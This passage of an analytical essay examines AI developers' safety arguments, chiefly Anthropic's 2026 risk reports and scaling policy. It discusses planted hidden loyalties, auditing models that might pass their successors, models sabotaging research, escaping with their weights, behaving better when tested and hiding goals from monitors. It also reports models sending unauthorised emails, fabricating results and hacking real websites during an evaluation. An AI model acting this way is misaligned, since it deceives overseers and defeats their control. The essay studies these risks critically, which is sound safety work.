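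AI systems also do part of the auditing. In February, Anthropic relied on earlier Claude models to run or score some of its alignment tests, and it trusted them mainly because of dozens of hours of human review. That review is a reasonable check for accidental errors, but if someone had planted the same loyalty in several generations of models, the auditing model might deliberately pass its successor. A developer could reduce this danger by using another company's models for some of the audit.

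A hidden loyalty would be most dangerous once the model was working inside a government. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a misaligned model in an agency can pose a risk that looks just like a disloyal employee's, but that insider-risk programmes have not adapted to it. Governments could continuously monitor the models they use, as they do staff in sensitive jobs. Forethought recommends that armies develop their AI with several independent providers, so that one compromised supplier cannot control the whole force.

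### When the suspect writes the argument

The person who approves this safety argument could be the attacker, whereas in the argument about biological weapons, the developer and the public both want to stop the attacker. A chief executive who planned to seize power could appoint friendly reviewers, withhold a private model from testing, or have a secretly loyal model do badly in tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

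The developer therefore needs evidence that its leaders cannot control. It could come from outside reviewers with their own access, or from staff with a safe way to report wrongdoing. In March, Anthropic published an update to its rules on reporting breaches of its safety policy that added more channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. Staff reporting helps only while employees can see what is happening. If AI systems take over the work, there may be nobody left to report wrongdoing, so Forethought suggests setting up those systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup.

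A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought still expects them to help, partly because many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. An executive who would have to dismiss a board, silence auditors and rewrite access rules may never try. Forethought also argues that even powerful leaders have reason to support protections, because they can't be sure that they would win. Controls that a leader can't remove without someone else's consent, such as contract terms or legal requirements, would be better still.

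The strongest practical test would be a realistic exercise, of the kind Forethought recommends, in which a trusted team tries to get unrestricted access to the developer's best model and plant a hidden loyalty in it. To test the argument fully, the team would need to play the chief executive as well as an ordinary employee, with the power to give orders and put pressure on staff. If the team failed even with that power, the developer would have much better evidence than a written policy provides, and if it succeeded, the developer would know which control to repair.

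### What a trial cannot measure

Researchers can use harmless laboratory tasks to test how much an AI system would help with a biological attack, though the link to a real attack is uncertain. A suitable stand-in for a seizure of power is much harder to find. A developer can measure hacking, persuasion or planning separately, but whether a coup succeeds also depends on how soldiers, judges, rivals and the public respond. A war game could include some of these responses, but players may act differently from people in a real coup because they don't risk being arrested or shot.

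History doesn't provide a usable baseline either. There were more than 200 successful coups worldwide in about 60 years, or over three a year, but this average combines unstable regimes with countries that have not had a coup for centuries. Most of the plotters needed human supporters, and AI might remove that need. Past success rates could therefore badly understate the danger from future attempts.

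An argument that safeguards contain the risk is easier to test than an argument that the model does not add to it. A developer can safely find out whether its model refuses an illegal order, whether an executive can bypass the logs, and whether auditors detect a secret loyalty planted as a test, but it cannot run a trial of how much its model would help a president take over the country. Once models are good at hacking, strategy and research, the cautious choice is to assume that they could help with a takeover and to test the safeguards.

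### Sharing without arming everyone

Restricting access to a company's best model can strengthen the safety argument about biological weapons but weaken the one about the seizure of power, because it limits misuse by outsiders and gives the company's own leaders an advantage. If the company shares the model with everyone, no small group has exclusive access, but terrorists and criminals can use it too.

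Forethought proposes different levels of sharing for different abilities:

- Developers should usually share help with strategy widely, because many people benefit from it and rivals can use it to resist a takeover.
- They should first give powerful hacking abilities to those who protect critical systems, and have several parties monitor the use.
- They should share research abilities with employees and auditors, so that nobody can plant a loyalty that only one small group knows how to detect.
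- They should keep military abilities away from the public, with several government bodies overseeing their development and use.

The proposal shows that the conflict is often smaller than it seems. Giving rival political parties equally good advice does not require giving anyone instructions for making a pathogen. Biology filters also do little to concentrate political power, because a pathogen is of little use for governing a country. The conflict is sharpest for hacking, because the same skill can protect an army's systems or take them over.

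Releasing Model 2 would reduce the insiders' advantage but might help competitors speed up their research. Sharing it only with outside evaluators would let others learn what it can do without spreading it widely. The evaluators could warn others if the private lead became too large, but they could not use the model to defend a country unless someone authorized them to.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

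Forethought is especially hopeful about contracts between AI companies and governments, because a government cannot change the terms by itself. Insisting on such terms can hurt a company, as Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense shows. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

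In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

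The limits Anthropic wanted would support a mitigation argument about open loyalty, because surveillance of citizens and weapons that need no human soldiers are two of the main ways AI could free a leader from depending on other people. A developer that accepts any use the government wants has to rely on the government's own rules and the model's training to prevent abuse.

The government's concern also has some basis in the threat model, because a company that can change a model the military uses could in principle plant a hidden loyalty in it or disable it during a crisis. Even without evidence that this has happened, an army would understandably want to limit a supplier's control. But an open restriction in a contract differs from a secret change to a model, because the government can read the restriction, reject it or buy from someone else.

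A better arrangement would limit both the developer and the government. They could agree on a fixed version of the model, store its fingerprint with several independent bodies, and require joint approval for any change. The legislature could set the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and courts could enforce them. This would make it harder for the developer to interfere with the military and for the executive branch to remove the limits by itself.

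## Does a risk count if other developers' models pose it too?

A government that dislikes Anthropic's terms can buy from another company, and an attacker whom Claude refuses can try another chatbot. A developer's claim that its model does not contribute to a risk can therefore be true at the margin, because rival models already offer the same help, even though the model would contribute to the risk if those rivals did not exist.

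The baseline often determines whether a developer is measuring absolute or marginal risk. Anthropic compared its Claude 4 models with the tools of 2023, so it came close to measuring absolute risk. If the control group could have used a rival's newest model, the trial would have measured marginal risk, and the uplift would probably have been smaller.

### Three models and one attacker

Suppose three companies each offer a model that gives an attacker the help he needs 30% of the time, and he cannot get this help anywhere else. If the models' results are independent, all three fail to help him 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% of the time, so he gets help 65.7% of the time. If one company withdraws its model, he still gets help 51% of the time. Each model therefore adds only 14.7 percentage points to his chance of getting help when the other two are available.

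The three contributions add up to 44.1 points, which is 21.6 less than the total of 65.7. The difference comes from cases in which at least two models would help the attacker, so withdrawing any one model would not stop them. This gap grows as more companies enter the market.

| Similar models on the market | Chance that the attacker gets help | Points that each model adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 |
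| 2 | 51% | 21 |
| 3 | 65.7% | 14.7 |
| 5 | 83.2% | 7.2 |
| 10 | 97.2% | 1.2 |

A rule that allowed each model to add at most 15 points would forbid a single model but permit ten, even though the attacker is far more likely to get help from ten.

If all three models instead fail in the same cases, for example because one jailbreak works on all of them, the attacker gets help 30% of the time, and withdrawing any one model doesn't lower that rate. Each company can then truthfully say that its model adds no risk, even though the three models together cause all of the risk.

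Other companies' models can also make a new model more dangerous. Suppose an attack has two steps and a novice has a 1% chance of completing each, or 0.01% overall. A new model that raises his chance at the first step to 50% raises his overall chance to 0.5%. But if a rival's model has already raised his chance at the second step to 50%, the new model raises his overall chance from 0.5% to 25%. A developer that wants to rely on marginal risk therefore has to test its model in combination with others, as well as compare it with them.

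### What Anthropic has to disclose

Anthropic assesses the residual risk from each threat and also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

If Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high and decides to go ahead partly because its own share is small, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what good will come of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

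Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying the policy, make the final decision. If marginal risk plays a "major role", the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the Risk Report. The trust is an independent group that can elect most of the board, according to Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026).

This is a useful check, because executives under commercial pressure will be tempted to point to a worse competitor. But the policy does not define a "major role", so the executives who want to go ahead may influence whether they need permission. Mowshowitz would remove the condition and require the board and the trust to approve any substantial increase in capabilities.

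In its February report, Anthropic also considered what the risk from automated research would be if every developer had similar models and practices. This is a better question than how much risk one model adds. In the three-model example, the risk is 65.7% if the models fail independently and 30% if they fail together, so no company could dismiss its own model's risk because other models pose it too.

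### Promises that depend on competitors

Besides the two situations in which Anthropic promises to delay its work, the table shows two in which it promises less.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads in building a model that can automate research | To delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
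| All competitors with such models can show that their risks are contained | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weaker safeguards | Nothing specific |

Anthropic's list leaves out the situation in the last row. Mowshowitz points out that this situation is the most likely one, and presumes that Anthropic would go ahead if it thought its safeguards were sufficiently better than the competitor's. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but that does not oblige it to pause.

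Williams and Freund explain that earlier versions of the policy also allowed exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version had a broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

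Williams and Freund note, however, that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were careless, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors are careful or it has a clear lead. This change matters most when Anthropic does not know what its competitors are doing, which it expects to happen often. In that situation, Anthropic would have kept the strict safeguards under the old policy, but it now keeps the weaker ones.

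### The rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in Europe

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a clause much like Anthropic's old one. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are stronger.

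These conditions stop OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but they still allow safeguards to weaken across the industry. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a careless company's model helps an attacker 60% of the time. Three other companies' models each help him 10% of the time, and only in cases where the careless company's model would too. Those three companies could let their rates rise to 50% without adding to the total risk. If the careless company then cut its rate to 10%, the attacker would still get help 50% of the time. A company that relaxes its safeguards because of a rival should therefore promise to restore them when the rival improves its own.

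Google DeepMind was less specific. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it recommended some protections for the whole industry, because they do much less good if only one company adopts them. It added that its own adoption might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too. A year later, Anthropic introduced a similar distinction between its own plans and its advice to the industry.

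The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, takes a stricter approach. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. The code allows lighter checks for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing one. For example, the developer may not need to bring in independent evaluators. But the existing model's risks must also be acceptable, and the developer must know enough about that model's design, abilities and safeguards to make the comparison, which is usually possible only with its own models.

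The European comparison therefore works differently from a marginal argument. A company can save effort by showing that its new model is as safe as another model, but only if that other model is safe, so showing that the new model is no more dangerous than a rival's dangerous model doesn't help.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 of the policy, defends the company's view that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued. It argues that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

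The three-model example supports part of this argument, because a company that acts alone pays the full cost of its safeguards for a small part of the possible benefit. If one company strengthens its safeguards so that its model helps the attacker 10% of the time instead of 30%, his overall chance of getting help falls from 65.7% to 55.9%. If all three companies do so, it falls to 27.1%. If the models always fail in the same cases, his chance stays at 30% when one company acts and falls to 10% when all three do.

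Karnofsky also thinks the old promise required something Anthropic could not deliver. He sees no realistic way to protect model weights from the most capable states within a few years, except by pausing or by severely restricting how the company uses its models. The prospect of a pause also distorted Anthropic's assessments, because staff had a strong reason to find that a model was still below the next threshold. Williams and Freund take this problem seriously too, and add that if Anthropic had kept the promise in place and relied on its escape clause, it would have had a similar incentive to claim that its marginal risk was small.

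He thinks Anthropic could be right to pause alone in some circumstances, but doubts that anyone can describe them well enough in advance to bind the company. He expects that a pause now would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors attract money and staff. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

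### What the critics think was lost

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep the promise. But in his first article on version 3, he argues that the company should face consequences for breaking it, because people had relied on it when deciding whether to support Anthropic or work there. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger now says he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. Oliver Habryka, another critic, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also wants the company held to account.

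Mowshowitz's larger worry is that Anthropic can now use its competitors as an excuse for almost any release. The old escape clause was written for a case where another developer had crossed a threshold, or was about to, and Anthropic would add little to the risk. Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first, when it may add a lot to the risk. He also fears that without a commitment to pause, Anthropic will stop preparing for a pause and may not be able to do it when it needs to.

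Williams and Freund identify another loss, the credible warning a company sends when it gives up revenue because it thinks its technology is too dangerous. That warning might persuade governments to make everyone slow down. A Risk Report in which the company admits to an unacceptable risk but still defends the release would have much less effect. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, though, so they consider the loss smaller than some critics do.

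In November, the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people have signed it, according to the center's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The signers object that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", as quoted in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its commitments. Exame treats the dropped promise to pause as central to this accusation.

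The signers are right that a company cannot easily claim special credit for caution after withdrawing its most demanding promise. But in their short statement they do not answer Karnofsky's argument about what would happen if Anthropic stopped alone. The signers also include people who want AI to advance faster, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of support for a pause. The complaint in Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* that Anthropic weakened its commitments "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which the company announced and explained at length.

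A better objection is that every developer can make the same argument about the others. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing against less responsible companies, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said his company pursues self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, as the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* reports. If each company continues because the other does, each can be right about its own marginal effect, and the two can still create a danger together that neither wants.

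### Would a lone pause help?

Whether such a risk counts depends mainly on how other developers would respond if one developer paused. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful developer and a careless one are equally likely to build the first extremely powerful system. The chance of catastrophe is 4% if the careful developer builds it first and 10% if the careless one does, so the average is 7%. If the careful developer pauses, the careless one is sure to be first and the risk rises to 10%.

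Now suppose the pause might persuade governments to slow everyone down, which would cut the risk to 2%. The pause then reduces the expected risk if it has more than a 37.5% chance of persuading them. It could also reduce the risk without government action, if the careless developer stopped rushing once nobody was close behind and the risk it posed fell below 7%.

Karnofsky expects that a developer pausing alone would persuade few people in today's politics. Events in September only partly support this. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of extinction, his post drew more than 170 million views, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown within days. One person's sacrifice can evidently attract attention, and a leading company's might attract more. But President Trump, whose support mattered most, dismissed the warnings as a hoax.

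*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the usual case against a lone pause leaves out many of its possible effects. One is that a pause could also slow companies that copy the leader. The Center for AI Safety argues that a slowdown in America would probably slow Chinese developers too, because they often train their models on the answers of American ones. A pause by Anthropic alone would slow Chinese developers less, since they could copy OpenAI or Google instead.

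OpenAI's experience shows that a company can pause some of its work without falling behind. It paused some training in the summer and released Astra, one of the world's leading models, in September. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that a spokesperson has since cited the pause as evidence of the company's caution. But this pause was short and partial, and Karnofsky was concerned about one that might last for years.

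Anthropic can also hold back without having promised to. When the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic for, among other things, dropping the commitment, Amodei replied by listing costly steps the company had taken for safety, including delaying Mythos and filtering biology very aggressively. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz agrees that these steps came at a substantial cost. They are good evidence that Anthropic will sacrifice some revenue for safety, but delaying a release is much easier than stopping development while a rival catches up. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time at a significant cost.

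Karnofsky has the better case against a rigid promise to stop regardless of what competitors do, because Anthropic would probably have rewritten it just when it began to matter. But that does not justify replacing it with so few firm commitments. Williams and Freund suggest two that would not require Anthropic to stop alone or to know anything about its competitors: a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, and board approval before it releases any model above a certain level of capability.

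## Is the list complete, and can the threats be judged separately?

A developer can have a good argument about every threat on its list and still be wrong about the total risk. A threat may be missing from the list, or several arguments may depend on one premise that turns out to be false.

### How Anthropic chooses its threats

Anthropic studies many risks that are not among the four threats in its table, including political bias, self-harm, users' delusions and the effects of AI on jobs. In an appendix to its February Risk Report, Anthropic explains that it gives extra attention to a few threats because it expects this to produce more robust safeguards than spreading its effort over many. It chooses the threats by four criteria:

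- The possible damage is large and fairly likely. Anthropic sometimes makes a rough estimate of the expected damage, which is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size and summed over all harms. At other times it reasons informally.
- AI clearly adds to the risk that other technologies and existing conditions already create.
- The threat is plausible in light of history. Anthropic gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or have done little damage, unless it has a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern.
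- Work on the threat would prepare the company for other threats, or the threat would give so little warning that the company has to prevent it instead of reacting to it.

The criterion about history needs its exception because a danger that AI creates for the first time has no history. Anthropic relies on the exception for two of its four threats, sabotage and automated research, since no AI system has caused a catastrophe through either.

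The table covers chemical and biological weapons but not radiological or nuclear ones, which might rank lower on the criteria. AI's contribution to a nuclear weapon is less clear, because the main obstacle is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot cannot supply. A radiological weapon, which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, is easier to build but would kill far fewer people than a pandemic. This reasoning is sound for a lone graduate but weaker for a government that already has the material and lacks specialists, because a model that can replace specialists would make up for that shortage.

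### Why cyberattack is not on the list

Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattack, although OpenAI has separate thresholds for cybersecurity. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd. He understands the argument that hacking is not catastrophic enough by itself, but thinks a developer has to deal with it in practice.

He has a good case, partly because hacking is a step in several threats that are on the list. Thieves need it to steal weights, and a misaligned model might need it to escape. But a developer that tested for hacking only as a step in those threats would overlook the combined damage of many ordinary attacks. If, to use invented figures, AI enabled 20,000 extra attacks a year and each cost its victims $10 million, no single attack would be a catastrophe, but together they would cost $200 billion. A list of catastrophic events has no obvious place for such a loss.

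### What the other arguments cannot cover

Suppose, again with invented figures, a developer shows that each of four listed threats adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Together they add at most 0.4 points. If a fifth threat that nobody listed adds two points, the total could be 2.4 points, and more evidence about the first four would not reveal the mistake.

A claim that a model is generally weak can also cover threats that nobody has listed. If a model cannot do any long task reliably, it cannot reliably carry out an unforeseen plot that requires one. Anthropic (2025) began with this kind of evidence in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4. It found the evidence strongly reassuring about harm that would take extended, reliable work without detection, but less so about harm from a single action. The company therefore also analysed each route to harm separately.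 As models improve, general weakness becomes harder to claim, and the safety argument depends more on whether the list of threats is complete.

The same problem arises within a single threat. Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe:

- It could hold back effort on safety research across the board, or sabotage particular projects.
- It could hide flaws in code for later misaligned models to use, or poison the data that trains them.
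- It could escape with its own weights, or keep running inside the company without permission.
- It could undermine research at other AI companies, or decisions in major governments.

In August, Anthropic claimed that this list was sufficient, essentially because it had looked for other routes and these were the best it could find. Mowshowitz rejects the claim, although he thinks the list is reasonable. A company that lists eight dangers and builds defences against them has learned little about how it would handle a ninth. The list would be better evidence if the people who built the defences had not seen it first.

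Narrowing a definition can also remove a danger from the list. In February, Anthropic's account of sabotage included models that make innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The August account excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code, although a model that corrupts safety research by accident can do as much harm as one that does it on purpose. Mowshowitz objects that most of the harm in OpenAI's failures over the summer was incidental, including unintended damage to the company's training process.

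### How to look for missing threats

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. A developer could estimate the number of threats in a similar way. Suppose one team lists ten routes to sabotage and another, working separately, lists eight, with five routes on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's routes, so it may have found about half of all routes, which would make 16 in total. The two lists contain 13 different routes, so about three would be missing. The estimate is probably too low if the teams have similar training, because they will tend to overlook the same routes.

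Engineers in other industries also have systematic methods for finding hazards. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three of them to an imaginary AI company that uses coding agents internally. These methods are designed to find accidents that can happen even when no component fails. For example, a monitor may correctly flag a harmful action, but if the alarm comes 30 minutes later, a fast agent may already have done the damage.

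Carlucci and colleagues compared the safety frameworks and laws that describe how such companies should work, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents named somebody who could expand the use of a model, but nobody with equal power to restrict it. They also did not assign responsibility for updating the rules on what agents may access. Code reviewers check one change at a time, so many small changes could weaken the company's protections without anyone deciding to weaken them.

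Companies may have people in these roles without saying so publicly, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. But the gaps illustrate a limit of Anthropic's eight routes, which cover only things that a model might do and leave out ways the company around it could lose control. The systematic methods do not guarantee a complete list either, because different analysts would draw up different lists. Their advantage is that critics can see which choices the analysts made.

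### Anthropic's argument about misaligned models

Even if the list were complete, the arguments would not be independent, because they all rely on the premise that models do not distort the evidence about themselves. A low score on a test of biology or research skill is not reassuring if the model failed on purpose, and a report from an AI monitor is useful only if the monitor is honest. Anthropic defends this premise mainly in its argument about misaligned models, so a mistake there would affect the other arguments too.

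In February, the argument consisted of four claims about Claude Opus 4.6. They mainly concerned "coherent" dangerous goals, which a model would pursue and try to hide across many different situations.

1. *Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce such goals.* Earlier models had shown no warning signs in wide use, and Opus 4.6 was similar to its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic also asked Opus 4.5 to rate its training tasks from 0 to 100 for how much they encouraged seeking power or influence. No task scored above 18, although the rating failed to run on a few. When researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, these tended to misbehave inconsistently or confess when questioned.
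2. *Tests found no evidence of such goals.* They did find smaller problems. Opus 4.6 occasionally sent emails without permission, and sometimes made up results when a tool failed. Anthropic put most of this down to overeagerness to finish the task.
3. *Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests.* Opus 4.5 had been poor at scheming subtly, even when testers tried to bring it out. However, Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at slipping a suspicious side task into its work unnoticed when testers told it to.
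4. *Its limits would make ambitious harm very difficult under monitoring.* It was poor at long, complex plans and at reasoning without writing its thoughts down. When it had to answer at once, it solved only about half of the maths problems that take a person three minutes.

Anthropic did not think any of the first three claims was enough by itself, but concluded from all of them together that dangerous coherent goals were very unlikely. It was less sure about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and relied more on safeguards against it.

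The claims are not independent, so together they provide less support than their number suggests. Passing the tests means little if the model can hide its goals, so the second claim depends on the third. Part of the first claim has the same weakness, because Opus 4.5's good record is reassuring only if that model was not hiding anything. Opus 4.5 also rated the training tasks, and it and earlier Claude models ran or scored some of the tests.

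Anthropic thought it very unlikely that a model would behave well for months after its release to avoid being caught, because it would expect earlier models to try this and fail first. Mowshowitz doubts that earlier failures would give such gradual warning. A model that understands the consequences of a failed attempt may not make one until it expects to succeed, which could be long after it first became capable of trying. The failures of weaker models are therefore most useful as a warning while models are still bad at judging their chances of success.

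### METR's review

METR (2026) reviewed this argument in March, using an unredacted version of Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

METR's main disagreement was about the second claim, particularly whether the tests would have found a problem if there had been one. Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned about whether it was in a test, and may have behaved better when it thought it was. METR also pointed to minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested they might have missed other things. Anthropic had acknowledged that the model's awareness of tests moderately affected its behaviour, but did not think this concealed any important problem. METR recommended investigating the effect of test awareness in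 more depth, along with the possibility that models disguise misaligned reasoning.

The fourth claim had some support from outside Anthropic. In its full review, METR (2026) drew on its own measurements of the length of software tasks Opus 4.6 could handle.

METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Its review of the argument about automated research relied on the same kind of evidence. That evidence is weaker here, because a model waiting for a better opportunity would not have caused an incident either.

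### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, still rated the risk as very low, but higher than for previous models. Axios reported that Anthropic raised the rating to low in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic discovered this only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.

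The August report also made the argument more formal. It divided misalignment into three kinds and calculated the expected harm from each as

expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards do not prevent.

| Kind of misalignment | Danger before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It occurs, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
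| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and limited to certain contexts | The expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

The formula is correct by definition, but the last factor is easy to get wrong. As Mowshowitz points out, if misalignment is pervasive and nobody knows about it, detection has already failed, so safeguards that depend on detection have probably failed too. Suppose safeguards normally stop 90% of harmful actions, but only 20% of those by a model that knows how to avoid the monitor. A developer that used the normal rate would count 10% of the harm when it should count 80%.

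Most of the August argument depends on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to check and control them. The company repeatedly treats a lack of evidence for misalignment as evidence that there is none, which is reasonable only if models cannot hide it. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities were false, which helps a reviewer decide what to check first.

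Anthropic thought that its arguments probably still supported a rating of very low, but chose low because it had become less certain of them. Mowshowitz notes that a lower rating would have been inconsistent, because Anthropic had separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts. He is inclined to say medium, but without numerical definitions of the ratings it is hard to tell how much he and Anthropic disagree.

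### When arguments share a premise

Suppose that a developer has four arguments that all assume that its models do not distort their own evaluations. There is a 5% chance that this premise is false. If it is false, each argument has a 20% chance of failing, and if it is true, each has a 0.1% chance. All of these figures are invented. The chance that any particular argument fails is then

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 1.1%.

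The table compares these arguments with four independent ones that each have the same 1.1% chance of failing.

| Outcome | Shared premise | Independent arguments |
|---|---|---|
| At least one argument fails | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| Two or more fail | 0.9% | 0.07% |
| All four fail | 0.008% | 0.0000014% |

When the arguments about different threats share a premise, they tend to fail together. This makes it slightly less likely that any of them fails, but about 13 times as likely that two or more do. That matters because failures can make each other worse. For example, a company whose tests wrongly clear a model of both sabotage and weapons knowledge may let that model help build the filters meant to block help with weapons.

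A developer that assesses the threats separately can easily miss most of this risk. If it takes the premise for granted in each of the four arguments, it will estimate a 0.1% chance of failure for each, or 0.4% in total. The real chance that at least one fails is about eight times as high.

The example also suggests putting more effort into checking the shared premise than into fixing individual arguments. If the developer removed every flaw that affects only one argument, the chance of at least one failure would fall only from 3.3% to 3.0%. If it instead cut the chance that the premise is false from 5% to 1%, the chance of at least one failure would fall to 1.0%.

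Finally, if a particular argument fails, the chance that the premise is false rises from 5% to 91%, and the chance that any other given argument fails rises from 1.1% to 18%. A developer should therefore check whether the cause of the failure affects its other arguments before repairing the one that failed.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows why. The company's models hacked websites during an evaluation, and its biological filters were off for eleven months on the contractors' platforms. These failures concern different safety arguments, but Anthropic noticed both only much later. It was also slow to recognise how much its research had accelerated. All of its arguments depend on the assumption that it would notice a serious failure in time to react, and each episode is a reason to trust that assumption less.

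### Threats that make each other worse

Some threats are connected even if the arguments about them share no premise. Anthropic measures the harm from sabotage by how much it would raise the chance of other catastrophes, and prioritizes forms of sabotage that could raise it by half or more. The size of the sabotage threat therefore depends on the size of the others.

Suppose the other threats together pose a 2% chance of catastrophe. Sabotage that raises this by half adds one percentage point. If faster AI research then raises the chance from the other threats to 6%, the same sabotage adds three points. Anthropic would have to triple its estimate of the harm from sabotage even if its models' behaviour had not changed.

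In February, Anthropic judged that the risk from each threat was low, with the caveat that the effects of accelerating progress were difficult to analyse. It did not estimate the combined risk. The chance of at least one catastrophe is no higher than the sum of the separate risks, provided that each estimate already allows for false premises and for the effects of the other threats. Readers cannot tell from a rating such as "low" whether the estimate behind it allows for these.

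### What safety engineers object to

Some engineers who work on safety cases in other industries think AI developers use the term without adopting enough of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise research on frontier AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to release a finished model. In their field, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. They compare AI models with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not merely because they do not crash in tests.

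They also object to dividing the case into parts, such as a separate safety case for the first stage of training, because the stages of development affect one another. Their objection applies to threats as well, since a decision about training can weaken an argument about monitoring that a different team wrote. For example, Anthropic's monitors read its models' written reasoning. If training rewards reasoning that looks good to a grader, models may learn to leave out what the monitors need to see. Mowshowitz reports that, according to the August Risk Report, Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to quite a lot of this pressure.

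Feakins and colleagues warn that such cases could become "paper safety", documents that merely confirm what the developer had already decided. Older industries have had this problem too. A review identified it after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recall in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*.

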